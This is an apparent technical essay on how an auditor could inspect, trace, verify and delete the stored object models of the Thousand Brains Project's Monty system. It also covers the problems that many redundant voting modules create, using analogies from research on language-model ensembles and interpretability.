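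Almost all of that went into learning from the 14 million photographs, which cover more than 21,000 categories. The network's users don't have to repeat this training for each new task. Calculated the same way, the additional training on household objects comes to about 11,000 times Monty's total. The preprint misprints the ratio for the transformer trained from scratch as "34,0000". It should be about 34,000, because that network went through the household images 75 times, compared with 25 for the pre-trained one.

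Monty's advantage was smaller after training. It was still more accurate than the transformers for a given amount of computation, but the computation it needs to recognise an object grows in proportion to the number of models in memory. Leadholm and colleagues expect future versions to need less computation by merging models and reusing common parts.

### What Monty could do by late 2026

By late 2026, Monty could learn stationary three-dimensional objects, recognise them and estimate their pose, using one module or several that voted. Goria cites the project's own benchmark page, which in October 2026 listed an accuracy of 98.3 per cent on 77 objects.

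Goria, who is outside the project, also ran Monty's benchmarks in a different simulator. Monty identified the object in 220 of 231 trials (95 per cent) with known rotations, and in 201 or 202 of 231 (87 per cent) with random rotations and noise. The first result is somewhat below the project's published figure, but it shows that Monty's performance doesn't depend on a single simulator.

The 2025 tests left out much of what the theory describes. Leadholm and colleagues had not tested objects that move or change shape, objects composed of other objects, or actions that alter the world. The project has since proposed representing an object's behaviour, such as a stapler opening and closing, as a sequence of changes at locations. As far as Goria knew in November 2026, nobody had implemented this. The project's list of talks up to April 2026 includes ultrasound as a real-world test, but the listing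 is not evidence of how well Monty performs in it. The 2024 paper by Clay and colleagues describes a much broader range of abilities as goals.

Goria's extension shows one way Monty might handle motion. Goria tested it on four simulated boxes that looked identical but had a weight hidden in different places. Monty without the extension identified 25 per cent of them, no better than chance. The extended version identified 79 per cent after observing three throws of each box. For each hypothesis, it calculated how the box should have flown and added the result to the evidence. Goria also tried to make the system discover how many different objects shared one surface. It succeeded with the boxes after going back over stored throws, but failed with look-alike household objects. For example, it found nine versions of a mustard bottle when there were four.

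## How much of Monty can an auditor read today?

Clay and colleagues chose explicit graphs for Monty partly because graphs make the system easier to interpret and debug. An auditor who opens a saved model of a mug can draw it and see a mug. The harder problems come from what a model leaves out, which a drawing doesn't always show.

### Decoding the current state

An auditor can sort a learning module's hypotheses by score to see the answer Monty would output at that moment, followed by the closest alternatives.

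The Thousand Brains Project's *Logging and Analysis* describes a function that plots these scores on the stored models, for up to four objects at a time. The project has also built a separate viewer, tbp.plot, for stepping through an episode and watching the hypotheses change. In a recorded demonstration, a developer selects one hypothesis and shows the path the sensor would have taken over the object if that hypothesis were true.

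Leadholm and colleagues plotted an episode in which Monty explored a red mug. The scores were fairly even at first. The sensor then moved from the handle to the rim and back, and soon only locations on the mug still had high scores. The red patches, some curved and some flat, would also have fitted a bowl if Monty had ignored their relative positions. The plots let an auditor see which candidates are left and roughly when the others dropped out.

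The scores also reflect similarities that people recognise. When Leadholm and colleagues used them to arrange ten objects in a tree, the branches matched the human categories of cutlery, boxes and cups. But the researchers picked objects that fall into clear groups, and the other 67 might not group as clearly. The groups also reflect only shape, so an auditor could conclude that Monty was sensing something cup-shaped, but not that it represents anything about drinking.

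People can also make sense of Monty's internal values for symmetry. Leadholm and colleagues give the example of a pencil, which looks the same when you roll it between your fingers but not when you turn it end over end. For all 77 objects, they checked whether the stored models line up in the orientations Monty identifies as symmetric. The match was close even when the orientations were far apart.

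That check compares Monty's models with themselves. If Monty had never learned the mug's handle, the check would confirm a symmetry that the real mug doesn't have. It also uses only the positions of the points, so it can't show whether the colours match.

An auditor can learn less about certainty from the scores, because they are unnormalised. With both weights at 1, a score of 5 can come from three perfect matches or from twenty mediocre ones. An auditor would have to run many episodes with known objects to measure how often Monty is right when the top score leads by a given amount.

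### Listing the stored models

Monty saves its models in a dictionary, a table of named entries that an auditor can read module by module and object by object. Each entry contains the locations of the points, the directions of the surface and the features. It also includes a small codebook for the features, which an auditor of the simulated columns would have had to find or rebuild.

However, Monty stores about 4 million numbers for the 77 household objects, or roughly 52,000 per object. If a point takes 17 numbers (three for location, nine for orientation, two for curvature and three for colour), each object has about 3,000 points, more than anyone would check one at a time. An auditor looking at a drawing of the points would easily notice a missing handle, but might miss a few dozen points with the wrong colour or surface direction.

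If researchers supply labels during training, the dictionary entry for a mug is called "mug"; otherwise Monty generates a name such as "new_object0". An auditor who plots the model stored as new_object0 and sees a cylinder with a handle can reasonably call it a mug, but a plain cylinder could be a can, a candle or a cup without a handle.

For experiments without labels, the program keeps two lists, one linking each graph to the true objects that went into it and the other linking each true object to its graphs. In the forum thread *Some Questions from the Documentation*, one of the developers explains that the learning module doesn't use these lists for recognition. They let experimenters tell whether a module has merged several objects into one graph or made several graphs for one object.

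Merging isn't always a fault. The developer gives the example of hot-air balloons, where one general model may be more useful than a detailed model of each balloon. An auditor still needs to know that merging has happened, and the lists work only if something identifies the true object. A simulator can do that, but in an ordinary kitchen someone would have to write down what the robot was touching.

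### Tracing a wrong answer

Monty's basic log has one row per episode, with the result and the number of steps. A detailed log records every step, including the pixels the sensor received. It is off by default because the files quickly become very large, and the Thousand Brains Project recommends it only for short runs. A third log stores the sequence of actions and the target, so that someone can repeat an episode exactly.

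A noisy run may not repeat exactly. When Goria repeated the noisy benchmark with unmodified Monty, the number of correct answers varied between runs. An auditor who notices a rare mistake in the basic log might not be able to reproduce it, so it is safer to turn on the detailed log before the run.

With the detailed log, an auditor can often link a change in the scores to a particular movement. Leadholm and colleagues show an episode in which Monty had sensed only the handle of a spoon, which could also have belonged to a fork. The sensor then jumped to a place where its models of the spoon and fork differ, and the scores shifted sharply at that step.

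The following mistake is invented, but it follows Monty's scoring rules. Suppose Monty learned a red mug only from the side, so its model has a wall, a rim and a handle but no base. It also learned a soup can with a white label and silver ends. Later it meets the mug upside down, touches the wall twice and the base twice, and reports a soup can. Both weights are 1, colour and curvature count equally, and the curvatures of the can's wall and the mug's wall are close enough to count as a match.

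| Observation | Best score for the mug | Best score for the soup can |
|---|---|---|
| Red, curved: wall, 4 cm from the base | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red, curved: wall, 2 cm from the base | 3 | 2 |
| Red, flat: centre of the base | 2 | 3.5 |
| Red, flat: 1 cm from the centre | 1 | 5 |

The auditor would start with this episode's row in the basic log, which shows that the object was a mug and the answer was wrong. Plots of the evidence for both objects then show the can overtaking the mug at the third observation. Colour can't be the reason, because it favoured the mug throughout.

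At that step the mug's score fell by exactly 1, the penalty for having no stored point near the hypothesised location. So the auditor draws the mug's model, marks that location on it and finds that the model has no points where the base should be. Clay and colleagues illustrate this kind of trace, from a change in a hypothesis's evidence back to the stored points near its location.

To confirm the cause, the auditor can let Monty learn the mug from below and then replay the same four observations. Each touch on the base now adds 2 points to the mug's score instead of subtracting 1, so the mug outscores the can 7 to 5. Few systems that learn from data allow such a direct test of an explanation.

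The can's lead of 5 to 1 in the original episode measured only how well the observations fitted the models in memory, so it was less decisive than it looked. Monty's next movement might not have corrected the mistake. Leadholm and colleagues also use a mug and a soup can to explain how Monty chooses a place to test. If the mug is ahead, the sensor goes to the handle, because that is the part of the mug's model furthest from the can's. Here the can is ahead, so the same rule would send the sensor to one of the can's flat ends. The result would support the can again if the sensor reached the mug's base, but count against it if the sensor reached the mug's open top.

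Longer episodes are harder to trace. Recent versions of Monty delete hypotheses that stop gaining evidence, so the mug might be missing from the final list. The auditor would then have to search the detailed log for the step where Monty deleted the last hypothesis about the mug.

How well people can do any of this is an open question. Leadholm, Clay, Goria and their co-authors report no study in which people tried to audit Monty, and neither do the Thousand Brains Project's guides to its logs and plots. The project's *Improve tbp.plot Visualizations During Learning and Inference* says that good visualisations make Monty easier to debug and understand, and describes improving them as ongoing work. That is very likely true for the developers, who know what a normal episode looks like. A fairer test would be to give outsiders models with planted faults, such as a mug without a base or two objects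 merged into one graph, and count how many faults they found.

### Deleting a model

The project's logging guide explains how to load and draw a model but not how to delete one. Deletion should be simple in principle, because each object has its own entry in the dictionary. An auditor could remove the mug's entry, save the file and load it again. Monty would then have no stored points from which to form a hypothesis about a mug.

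The models of the bowl and the jug would not change, because objects share no points. Monty might even recognise them slightly better with one fewer similar object in memory, because its accuracy fell a little as such objects accumulated.

An auditor would still need to test the deletion by presenting the mug again. Monty would probably report the object that fits next best, such as a cup. If nothing fitted and learning was switched on, it could learn the mug again under another name. If the models were learned without labels, the module might also have merged the mug with a jug, so that deleting the graph would remove both, or made two graphs of the mug, so that one would survive. Leadholm and colleagues didn't test deletion, so these expectations are based on how the program works.

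### What a complete list can miss

The hardest part of an audit is usually confirming that nothing was missed. Monty makes part of this easy because learning changes only the graph of the object it is exploring. An auditor who has read every graph in every module has therefore seen everything Monty has learned about objects. The rest of its behaviour comes from settings and human-written code, which can also be inspected.

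A full list of an object's surfaces can still miss hidden properties that affect how the object behaves. A plain box looks the same after half a turn, so Monty would report the two orientations as symmetric. But if a weight is hidden near one end, the turn moves the weight, and the box will fly differently when someone throws it.

Goria's four look-alike boxes pose this problem. Each measured 10 by 16 by 6 centimetres and contained a dense ball with 30 per cent of the total mass. In the first experiment, Monty learned the boxes with their labels from the same sample of surface points, so its four graphs were identical. An auditor who compared the graphs would find no difference, and that finding would accurately reflect what unmodified Monty had learned.

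Goria's extension adds nine numbers to each model to describe physical properties such as the object's mass, how that mass is distributed and how well the object bounces. The system estimated these numbers from eight throws of each box. In each trial, it sensed one box at 40 points, with 2 millimetres of noise, then observed three throws of 0.9 seconds each, sensing another 20 points after each throw. For comparison, Goria ran the same physics as a separate program that read Monty's hypotheses from outside. The table gives the results of 144 trials.

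| System | Correct box | Correct box and orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Monty | 25% | 9% |
| Separate program, reading the hypotheses once | 68% | 58% |
| Extended Monty | 79% | 70% |
| Separate program, reading them again after every throw | 84% | 78% |

The extension's advantage over the program that read once was statistically significant, but the difference between the last two rows was not. Goria found the same pattern with seven household items, including a banana and a hammer, each in four versions with different hidden weights. Over 1,008 trials, the extension identified 78 per cent, the program that kept reading 77 per cent, and the program that read once 68 per cent.

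Like an auditor, the separate program can only work with the hypotheses it reads. Before the throws, Monty's list of possible hypotheses often didn't include the true box in its true orientation, because nothing on the surface favored it. An auditor who reads a single snapshot could miss the right answer for the same reason.

In the extended system, the difference between the boxes is in the nine numbers, which a drawing of the surface doesn't show. The auditor has to know that these numbers exist and which of them to trust. In a vacuum, a heavy box and a light one fly alike if their mass is distributed in the same way. In a separate check with three uniform objects, Goria found that the error in the estimated mass after eight throws was still about three-quarters of the initial uncertainty. The error in the ratios that describe how the mass is spread was under 1 per cent. An auditor would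 find a figure for the mass in memory even though the throws had provided almost no information about it. The system also keeps a range of candidate values for each number, and a wide range would indicate that the number is uncertain.

Goria's second experiment removed the labels. The four boxes appeared in a stream of 40 episodes, each with five throws, and Monty stored a single surface model for all four boxes. The extension attached a list of physical variants to that model. After each episode, it assigned the throws to an existing variant or created a new one. When the stream ended, it revisited the stored episodes and split or merged variants where that explained the throws better.

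At the end of the stream, before this second pass, the system had four variants, the right number for the four boxes, but had mixed up which episodes belonged to which box. An auditor who only counted the variants would have missed the error. The second pass sorted the episodes perfectly in all three runs. The system then identified the box in every new test episode and predicted where it would land with an average error of 0.64 centimetres, compared with 4.37 centimetres for a single variant covering all four boxes.

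The method failed on the household items because the hidden weights shifted their balance too little for the throws to separate the variants. Even when Goria provided labels, the system identified the correct variant in only 55 per cent of the test episodes with the mustard bottle. An auditor could have listed without error all nine variants the system found for the bottle, but some of them would have matched no real difference between the bottles.

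## Do many redundant models make an audit easier or harder?

An auditor who can read one module's model of a mug may find that a thousand other modules each have their own. The extra models make it easier to work out how the system is currently identifying an object, but harder to list everything it has stored and much harder to delete any of it. Nobody has yet audited a thousand-brains system of that size, so the evidence consists of arithmetic, the details of how Monty's modules vote, and analogies with other AI systems, chiefly language models.

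### Decoding the current state

Suppose an auditor's reading of any one module is right 80 per cent of the time, and that readings of different modules go wrong independently. The auditor reads eleven modules and takes the majority, which is right when at least six readings are:

$$P=\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{\,11-k}=0.988$$

The error rate falls from 20 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

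The gain is larger still for unions of SDRs. A column that holds 100 codes at once gives an auditor about 250 false candidates from a codebook of 100,000. Another column holding the same 100 objects uses different cells for them, so it produces different false candidates. An auditor with codebooks for both columns can keep only the objects that appear on both lists, which leaves 0.6 false candidates on average. A third column reduces that to about 0.002.

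Both calculations assume independent errors. When errors tend to occur together, the Kish formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent readings the set is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here *k* is the number of readings and *φ̄* is the average correlation between their errors. The table applies the formula to the eleven readings. Its accuracy figures assume a simple form of correlation, in which all the readings are right or wrong together in a certain share of cases and independent in the rest.

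| Correlation between errors | Independent readings that eleven are worth | Majority of eleven is right | Majority of a very large number is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 98.8% | Practically always |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 97.0% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 95.1% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 91.3% | 92% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% |

At a correlation of 0.4, reading a thousand modules instead of eleven would gain less than one percentage point. This is because the variance of the share of correct votes never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ*, where *p* is the accuracy of one voter and *ρ* is the correlation between voters (*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, 2026). *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reaches a similar limit with a different model, in which a shared factor makes every voter more or less likely to err. If each voter is 80 per cent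 accurate and the correlation in that factor is 0.4, the majority's error rate levels off at about 9 per cent.

A majority vote can be wrong more often than its average member. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, shows that the majority's error rate is at most twice the average member's. If eleven readings are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong at most about 37 per cent of the time, because an average of 2.2 readings are wrong per vote and a wrong majority needs at least six.

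Panels of language models offer an analogy. Developers often ask several models to judge the same answer and then take the majority verdict. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right on 72 per cent of the questions, compared with about 94 per cent in a simulation where models with the same error rates voted independently. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time.

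Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, and a third of the questions were among those on which people disagreed most. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible answers. But the pattern also held on two other sets of questions about sentences, where the nine models were worth 2.4 and 2.5 votes.

Choosing voters that differ from one another helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares diverse ensembles with others of similar ability. The diverse ones gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct ones on nine. On the tenth, a set of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers and 1.2 fewer correct ones per 100, leaving more questions unanswered. An auditor might well accept that trade-off, because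 knowing that the models disagree is more useful than getting a wrong majority answer.

How far this applies to an audit depends on whether the correlated errors are in the modules or in the auditor's tools. If eleven modules all mistake a candle for a can, that is bad for the system, but an auditor who reads "can" from each of them has correctly read how the system classified the object. The auditor is misled about the system's state when the tools share an error, for example because one faulty program built all eleven codebooks.

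Voting complicates comparisons between redundant models, because modules that have exchanged votes are no longer independent sources. An auditor can get independent readings by taking them before the modules vote, or by separating each module's own evidence from the votes it received. In Monty, the auditor reads the candidates and scores directly, so taking a majority across modules removes little reading error. A majority helps most with SDRs in large unions and with noisy recordings from living tissue.

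### Listing what many modules store

Monty's modules can vote because researchers give every module the same name for the same object. The Thousand Brains Project's *Generalize Voting to Associative Connections* explains that, without these labels, each module assigns its own object IDs, so new_object0 might be a mug in one module and a bowl in another. The project compares this to the brain, where an SDR in one column must become linked to the different SDRs that other columns use for the same thing.

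An auditor therefore needs a codebook for every module. With a thousand unlabelled modules of 77 objects each, the auditor would have to identify 77,000 entries. This is manageable if the modules store objects as explicit graphs, because a program can compare the graphs' shapes, group the likely copies of an object such as a mug, and show the auditor one example from each group. The 2017 column model gives objects arbitrary codes, so a program can't group copies by comparing their codes.

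The connections that columns use for voting might help an auditor translate labels from one model to another. The project proposes that modules learn which IDs tend to occur together. If one module outputs new_object0 whenever another outputs new_object4, a link forms between the two IDs. An auditor who has identified new_object0 as a mug could then follow the link and label new_object4 without examining it.

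For this to work, both modules must have sensed the object at the same time often enough to form a link. The link must also mean that the two entries represent the same object, which isn't guaranteed. The project hopes that the same mechanism will connect the sight of a cow with the sound of mooing, and objects with the words for them. These associations are useful, but an auditor who treated them as translations would wrongly conclude that a sound module had stored a cow's shape. Forks and plates could also become linked simply because they often appear together.

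Merged models cause a related problem. If one module has a single model for all hot-air balloons and another has ten separate ones, all ten translate into the same model, and the auditor can't translate it back to a specific one of the ten.

The table would also have gaps. In a passage from *A Thousand Brains* that markNZed quoted on the Numenta forum, Hawkins writes that a column can send its vote to a small, random subset of other columns. For common objects, these links are enough to connect most modules. If each of 150,000 modules has voting links with 20 others chosen at random, and every module has a model of a mug, an auditor who starts at one module can reach nearly all the others in about four steps. If each link gives the right translation 99 per cent of the time, a chain of four is right about 96 per cent of the time.

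The table fails for rare objects, which are likely to be the content an auditor most needs translated. If each module has 20 links and only 1 per cent of modules hold an object, each holder is linked to an average of 0.2 other holders, and about 82 per cent of holders are linked to none. In a random network, the holders form one large connected group only when that average is above one, so more than 5 per cent of modules must hold the object.

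In a network of SDRs, each link is spread over many synapses. Suppose that each of the 40 cells for a mug has 25 voting synapses, which is within the range given in markNZed's thread, and that these synapses are spread evenly over 100 columns. Each column then supplies about ten synapses in total. An auditor with a codebook for one of those columns could easily look up the mug from ten known cells. Without a codebook, the auditor would have recovered at most a quarter of the mug's code in that column, mixed with cells for other objects.

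#### Translating locations

Identifying two modules' models as the same mug doesn't show which point in one model corresponds to the handle in the other. The Thousand Brains Project's *Use Pose for Voting* notes that poses in one module's models are arbitrary relative to those in another's, because each module has its own object-centred coordinates.

In Monty, an auditor can work out the conversion from one occasion when modules A and B both recognised the mug correctly. A point *p* in A's model corresponds to this point in B's:

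$$p_B=x_B+R_B^{-1}\left[s_A-s_B+R_A\,(p_A-x_A)\right]$$

Here *s* is a sensor's position in the shared body-centred frame, *x* is its location on the object and *R* is the object's orientation. The module's best hypothesis supplies *x* and *R*. The expression in brackets gives the handle's position relative to B's sensor, and the rest converts it into B's coordinates. If the object has rotational symmetry, several conversions fit its shape equally well, but they can give different positions for a label or a hidden weight.

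*Review of Reference Frame Transforms in Monty* (2025), a recorded project meeting, includes a proposal for modules to vote on the position of an object's centre instead. Two modules could then compare centres without sharing a coordinate system. However, an auditor would learn less about which parts correspond, and a module that had learned only a mug's handle would place the centre differently from one that had learned the whole mug.

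#### Features that differ between training runs

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders to study language models face a similar problem with codebooks. Two autoencoders trained on the same activity, but starting from different random numbers, produce different lists of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30 per cent of features were shared between runs for an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B.

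In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. They called a feature stable if a close match appeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5 per cent. About 52 per cent of features were stable and 10 per cent were unstable. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words, and removing them did little damage.

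Together, the unstable features covered much the same range of activity in every run, although each run divided it up differently, so they were not just noise. The researchers also pooled features from several runs and built new autoencoders from the most frequently recurring ones, which made the feature lists more stable without losing accuracy. These results suggest that an auditor of many columns should compare what groups of codes represent together before deciding that two columns have learned different things.

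Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2. Automatic descriptions of its features could still score well, but few of the features were stable across runs, which exposed the good scores as misleading. Agreement between separately trained columns could be a similar check on an auditor's labels. The analogy is limited, because an autoencoder is the auditor's instrument and its instability concerns how it divides up one unchanging network, whereas two columns are separate networks with separate memories.

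### Making sure nothing is missing

Random sampling works well for common content. If a fraction *f* of the modules hold an item, the number an auditor must read for a 95 per cent chance of finding it is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

When 1 per cent of modules hold the item, 299 random samples are enough, however large the system. If the auditor misses the item in one of every five modules that hold it, 373 samples are needed.

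The formula assumes a system much larger than the sample. For one of 150,000 modules, the number of copies makes an enormous difference.

| Modules that hold the item | Modules to read for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| 1,500 | About 300 |
| 100 | About 4,400 |
| 10 | About 38,800 |
| 1 | 142,500 |

If only one module holds the item, the auditor has to read 95 per cent of the modules to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If a random sample of 299 modules turns up nothing, the auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 1 per cent of modules hold the item, which could still mean more than a thousand copies.

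A program can read the models, so these figures are less discouraging for Monty than they look. If each module held the roughly 4 million numbers that Monty stored for 77 household objects, 150,000 modules would hold about 600 billion numbers, or a couple of terabytes, which a computer can scan in full. Recognising which models matter is harder. A program that groups similar graphs would put a unique model in a group of its own, but it would also separate out half-learned models of mugs, models that merge different objects, and models spoiled by noise. The auditor would have to look through all of those to find the one that mattered.

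An auditor looking for a particular object can present it and see which modules score it highly. This tests every module at once and needs no codebook, provided each module's sensor covers enough of the object. It can't reveal an object the auditor never thought to present.

A single store of knowledge would spare the auditor much of this work, since there would be only one inventory to check. With redundant models, the auditor has many chances to find knowledge that the modules share, but has to search many more places for knowledge that they don't share.

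### Tracing a decision through the votes

Disagreement among redundant models can show an auditor why the system made a mistake, but the final answer may not reveal that disagreement. In the voting tests by Leadholm and colleagues, Monty stopped once two modules had settled on an object. With eight modules, it could report a soup can while the other six still ranked a mug highest or hadn't settled, even if one of those six was the only module touching the handle.

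Monty keeps no tally of votes that would show where its modules differ. According to a reply in the forum thread *Trying to understand voting process*, a central module could collect votes, but this wouldn't help individual modules reach an answer faster. An auditor therefore has to look at each module's hypotheses to find disagreement.

A majority vote can conceal correct answers given by a minority, as an experiment with language models illustrates. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports how 15 models answered questions about the country's legal system. The majority vote scored 84.3 per cent and the best single model 90.5 per cent, although for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model was right. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

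The 98.4 per cent figure is weak evidence that the group knew the answers, because with four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one correct answer 98.7 per cent of the time. The comparison with the best single model is more informative, because it shows that a majority can override a voter that is usually right. An auditor therefore has reason to examine a dissenting module, but not to assume that it is probably correct.

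#### What a log of every vote would add

A complete log would show which module first proposed the can, when the others switched to it, and how much of each score came from votes. Because Monty adds votes to evidence, an auditor could subtract them to find which object each module would have scored highest on its own. Suppose a module gives the can 6 points and the mug 5, and votes supplied 3 of the can's points and none of the mug's. Without the votes, the mug would lead by 5 to 3.

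Subtracting a vote only approximates what would have happened without it. An early vote changes the scores that a module later sends to others, and can change where the sensor moves next. The auditor would need to replay the episode without that vote to find out whether it was decisive.

Besides the votes, the log would have to include each module's original scores and its full list of hypotheses from before each vote. Modules rescale their scores and can leave out weaker hypotheses before voting, so if "mug" scores just below the threshold, it does not appear in the votes.

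If every module votes with every other, eight modules send 56 votes at each step and 1,000 modules send 999,000. Saving one record per module at each step, along with the sensor positions, would be enough, since the auditor can recalculate how Monty shifted the hypotheses for each recipient. If each record held 100 hypotheses of 14 numbers, a 100-step episode with 1,000 modules would still produce 140 million numbers, or more than half a gigabyte. A practical compromise might be to save full records only when modules disagree strongly, though that would miss cases where they all make the same mistake.

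### Deleting an item from every module

Deletion is where redundancy does the most harm to an audit. Suppose an auditor has to remove an item from 1,000 modules, and that each removal works 99.9 per cent of the time. If failures are independent, the probability that at least one copy survives is

$$1-0.999^{1000}=0.63$$

To have a 95 per cent chance of removing every copy, the auditor could afford only about one failure in 19,500 removals.

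Correlated failures make a deletion easier to audit, although they make decoding harder. If one program deletes the item everywhere and either works or fails completely, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that no copy survives. Otherwise all 1,000 survive, which a simple test would reveal. Independent failures are worse for the auditor because they leave one or two stray copies.

Those surviving copies are hard to detect from the system's answers. Under the stopping rule in the voting tests, a single module that still had the mug could not decide the answer alone, so the auditor would present a mug, see Monty report a cup, and conclude that the deletion had worked. In the example above, there is a 26 per cent chance that two or more copies survive, and two might be enough for Monty to report a mug if both modules' sensors were on it. The auditor should therefore switch off voting and test every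 module separately.

#### Could voting bring the mug back?

In the current version of Monty, votes alone can't restore a deleted model. A vote for a mug has no effect on a module that has no hypotheses about mugs, and the vote contains none of the stored points the module would need to rebuild the model.

A surviving copy could make relearning easier, though. When researchers train Monty with labels, they supply an object's name and orientation, and a vote contains both. Monty's modules don't currently learn from votes about unfamiliar objects. If developers allowed them to, one surviving module could label the mug for all the others. Each of the others would still have to sense the mug, but would then store it under its old name and in a compatible frame.

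In the simulated columns, a partial deletion is riskier than a complete one. A column that has lost all its links from the features of a cup to the code for a cup won't recognise one, however the other columns vote. If the auditor has only weakened those links, the column might fail when tested alone but succeed with votes from other columns. The auditor would have to test each column both with and without voting.

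#### Backup components in language models

Research on language models provides the closest analogy to a system that keeps working after an auditor removes part of it, an effect researchers call self-repair. The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, which can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that move information between words, play a large part in producing the name.

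Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing these three heads changes the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component when an auditor measures components one at a time in the intact model. They instead measure the effect of removing each component both in the intact model and after removing the main heads, then look for components whose effect has grown. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.94 at identifying the eight backups, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When the researchers removed other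 sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute the idea that backups switch on. They argue that the compensating components are active all along and work against the main component, like a counterweight. Removing the main component releases the counterweight, which softens the loss. To test this, they varied the main component's signal gradually instead of removing it. If a component *r* were a dormant backup, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. A counterweight should follow a straight line:

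$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Here *λ* is 1 when the main signal is intact, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed, and *γ* is negative for a counterweight. In four language models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 directions (small units of computation) had a slope clearly different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the main signal. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads behaved as counterweights.

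The dispute matters for an audit because an auditor can find a counterweight without removing anything. The model's fixed weights also partly predicted the strength of the response, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. But the researchers chose the 81 directions for their connection to words for true and false, so the proportion may not hold more widely.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that both effects can occur in one model. As the researchers removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, backup heads responded more strongly, while heads that normally suppress copied words gradually stopped doing so. This loss of suppression seems to remove an opposing influence. Cutting only the direct path from the removed heads did not produce the same response in the backup heads, so indirect effects must contribute to it.

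Monty's spare copies are easier to find than these backups. Every module with a model of the mug has an entry for it in its dictionary, whether or not the module influenced the last answer, so an auditor can find the copies before anything fails. A thousand-brains system built from simulated neurons would have no such list. Its auditor would have to measure the remaining columns again after each deletion, because a column that seemed irrelevant to recognising mugs might recognise them quite well once the others had stopped.

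## Can an auditor tell what the system is trying to do?

Monty's graphs describe objects, so an auditor who has read everything it stores about mugs still doesn't know why its sensor has just jumped to a handle. The reasons for a movement come from messages that the learning modules send to the motor system and from rules that programmers wrote.

### How Monty chooses a movement

Some of Monty's policies, or rules for choosing actions, do not use stored object models. For example, one policy turns the camera at random, and another moves the finger-like sensor along curves.

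Other movements depend on the stored models. Each learning module contains a goal-state generator, which can send the motor system a goal state. This is a CMP message that gives a desired location and orientation for the sensor. The motor system has to find the actions that achieve it.

When several modules send goal states at once, the motor system follows the one with the highest confidence. Leadholm and colleagues intend confidence to measure how important it is to act on the goal, but as a simple stand-in they divide the score of the module's best hypothesis by the number of observations the module has received. A module whose best hypothesis has 9 points after 5 observations has a confidence of 1.8, and one with 24 points after 20 observations has a confidence of 1.2, so the motor system moves the sensor according to the first module's goal state.

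The number therefore measures how well the observations have fitted one model on average, not how close the other models' scores are. The first module might have nearly ruled out every other object, while the second has a spoon at 24 points and a fork at 23 and would gain far more from a well-chosen movement. An auditor who took "confidence" to mean the value of the goal would misread it.

### The hypothesis-testing policy

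Monty uses goal states to separate candidates that are hard to tell apart. This hypothesis-testing policy starts only when a module has taken a minimum number of steps and its best hypothesis has enough evidence. The module then takes the best hypothesis for the leading object and the best one for the runner-up, and lays one stored model over the other:

$$x_i=R_m(p_i-p^*),\qquad y_j=R_q(q_j-q^*)$$

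Here *pᵢ* and *qⱼ* are the stored points of the leading object and the runner-up, *p\** and *q\** are the places where the two hypotheses put the sensor, and *R* turns each model to its hypothesised orientation. The two models now overlap at the sensor. For each point on the leading object, the module finds the nearest point on the runner-up, then picks the point for which that distance is largest:

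$$i^*=\arg\max_i\;\min_j\;\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert$$

In the recorded episode with the spoon and the fork, Monty had sensed only a handle before it used this rule. The distances below are invented to show how the rule would work if the spoon were slightly ahead.

| Point on the spoon | Nearest point on the fork | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the handle | Middle of the handle | 0.1 cm |
| Neck | Neck | 0.3 cm |
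| Bottom of the bowl | Base of an inner tine | 0.7 cm |
| Widest part of the rim | Side of an outer tine | 0.9 cm |

The module would send a goal state that puts the sensor in front of the widest part of the rim. The sensor would detect metal there if the object is a spoon, or empty space beyond the outer tine if it is a fork. The same method can distinguish two orientations of one object, such as a mug with its handle on the left or on the right.

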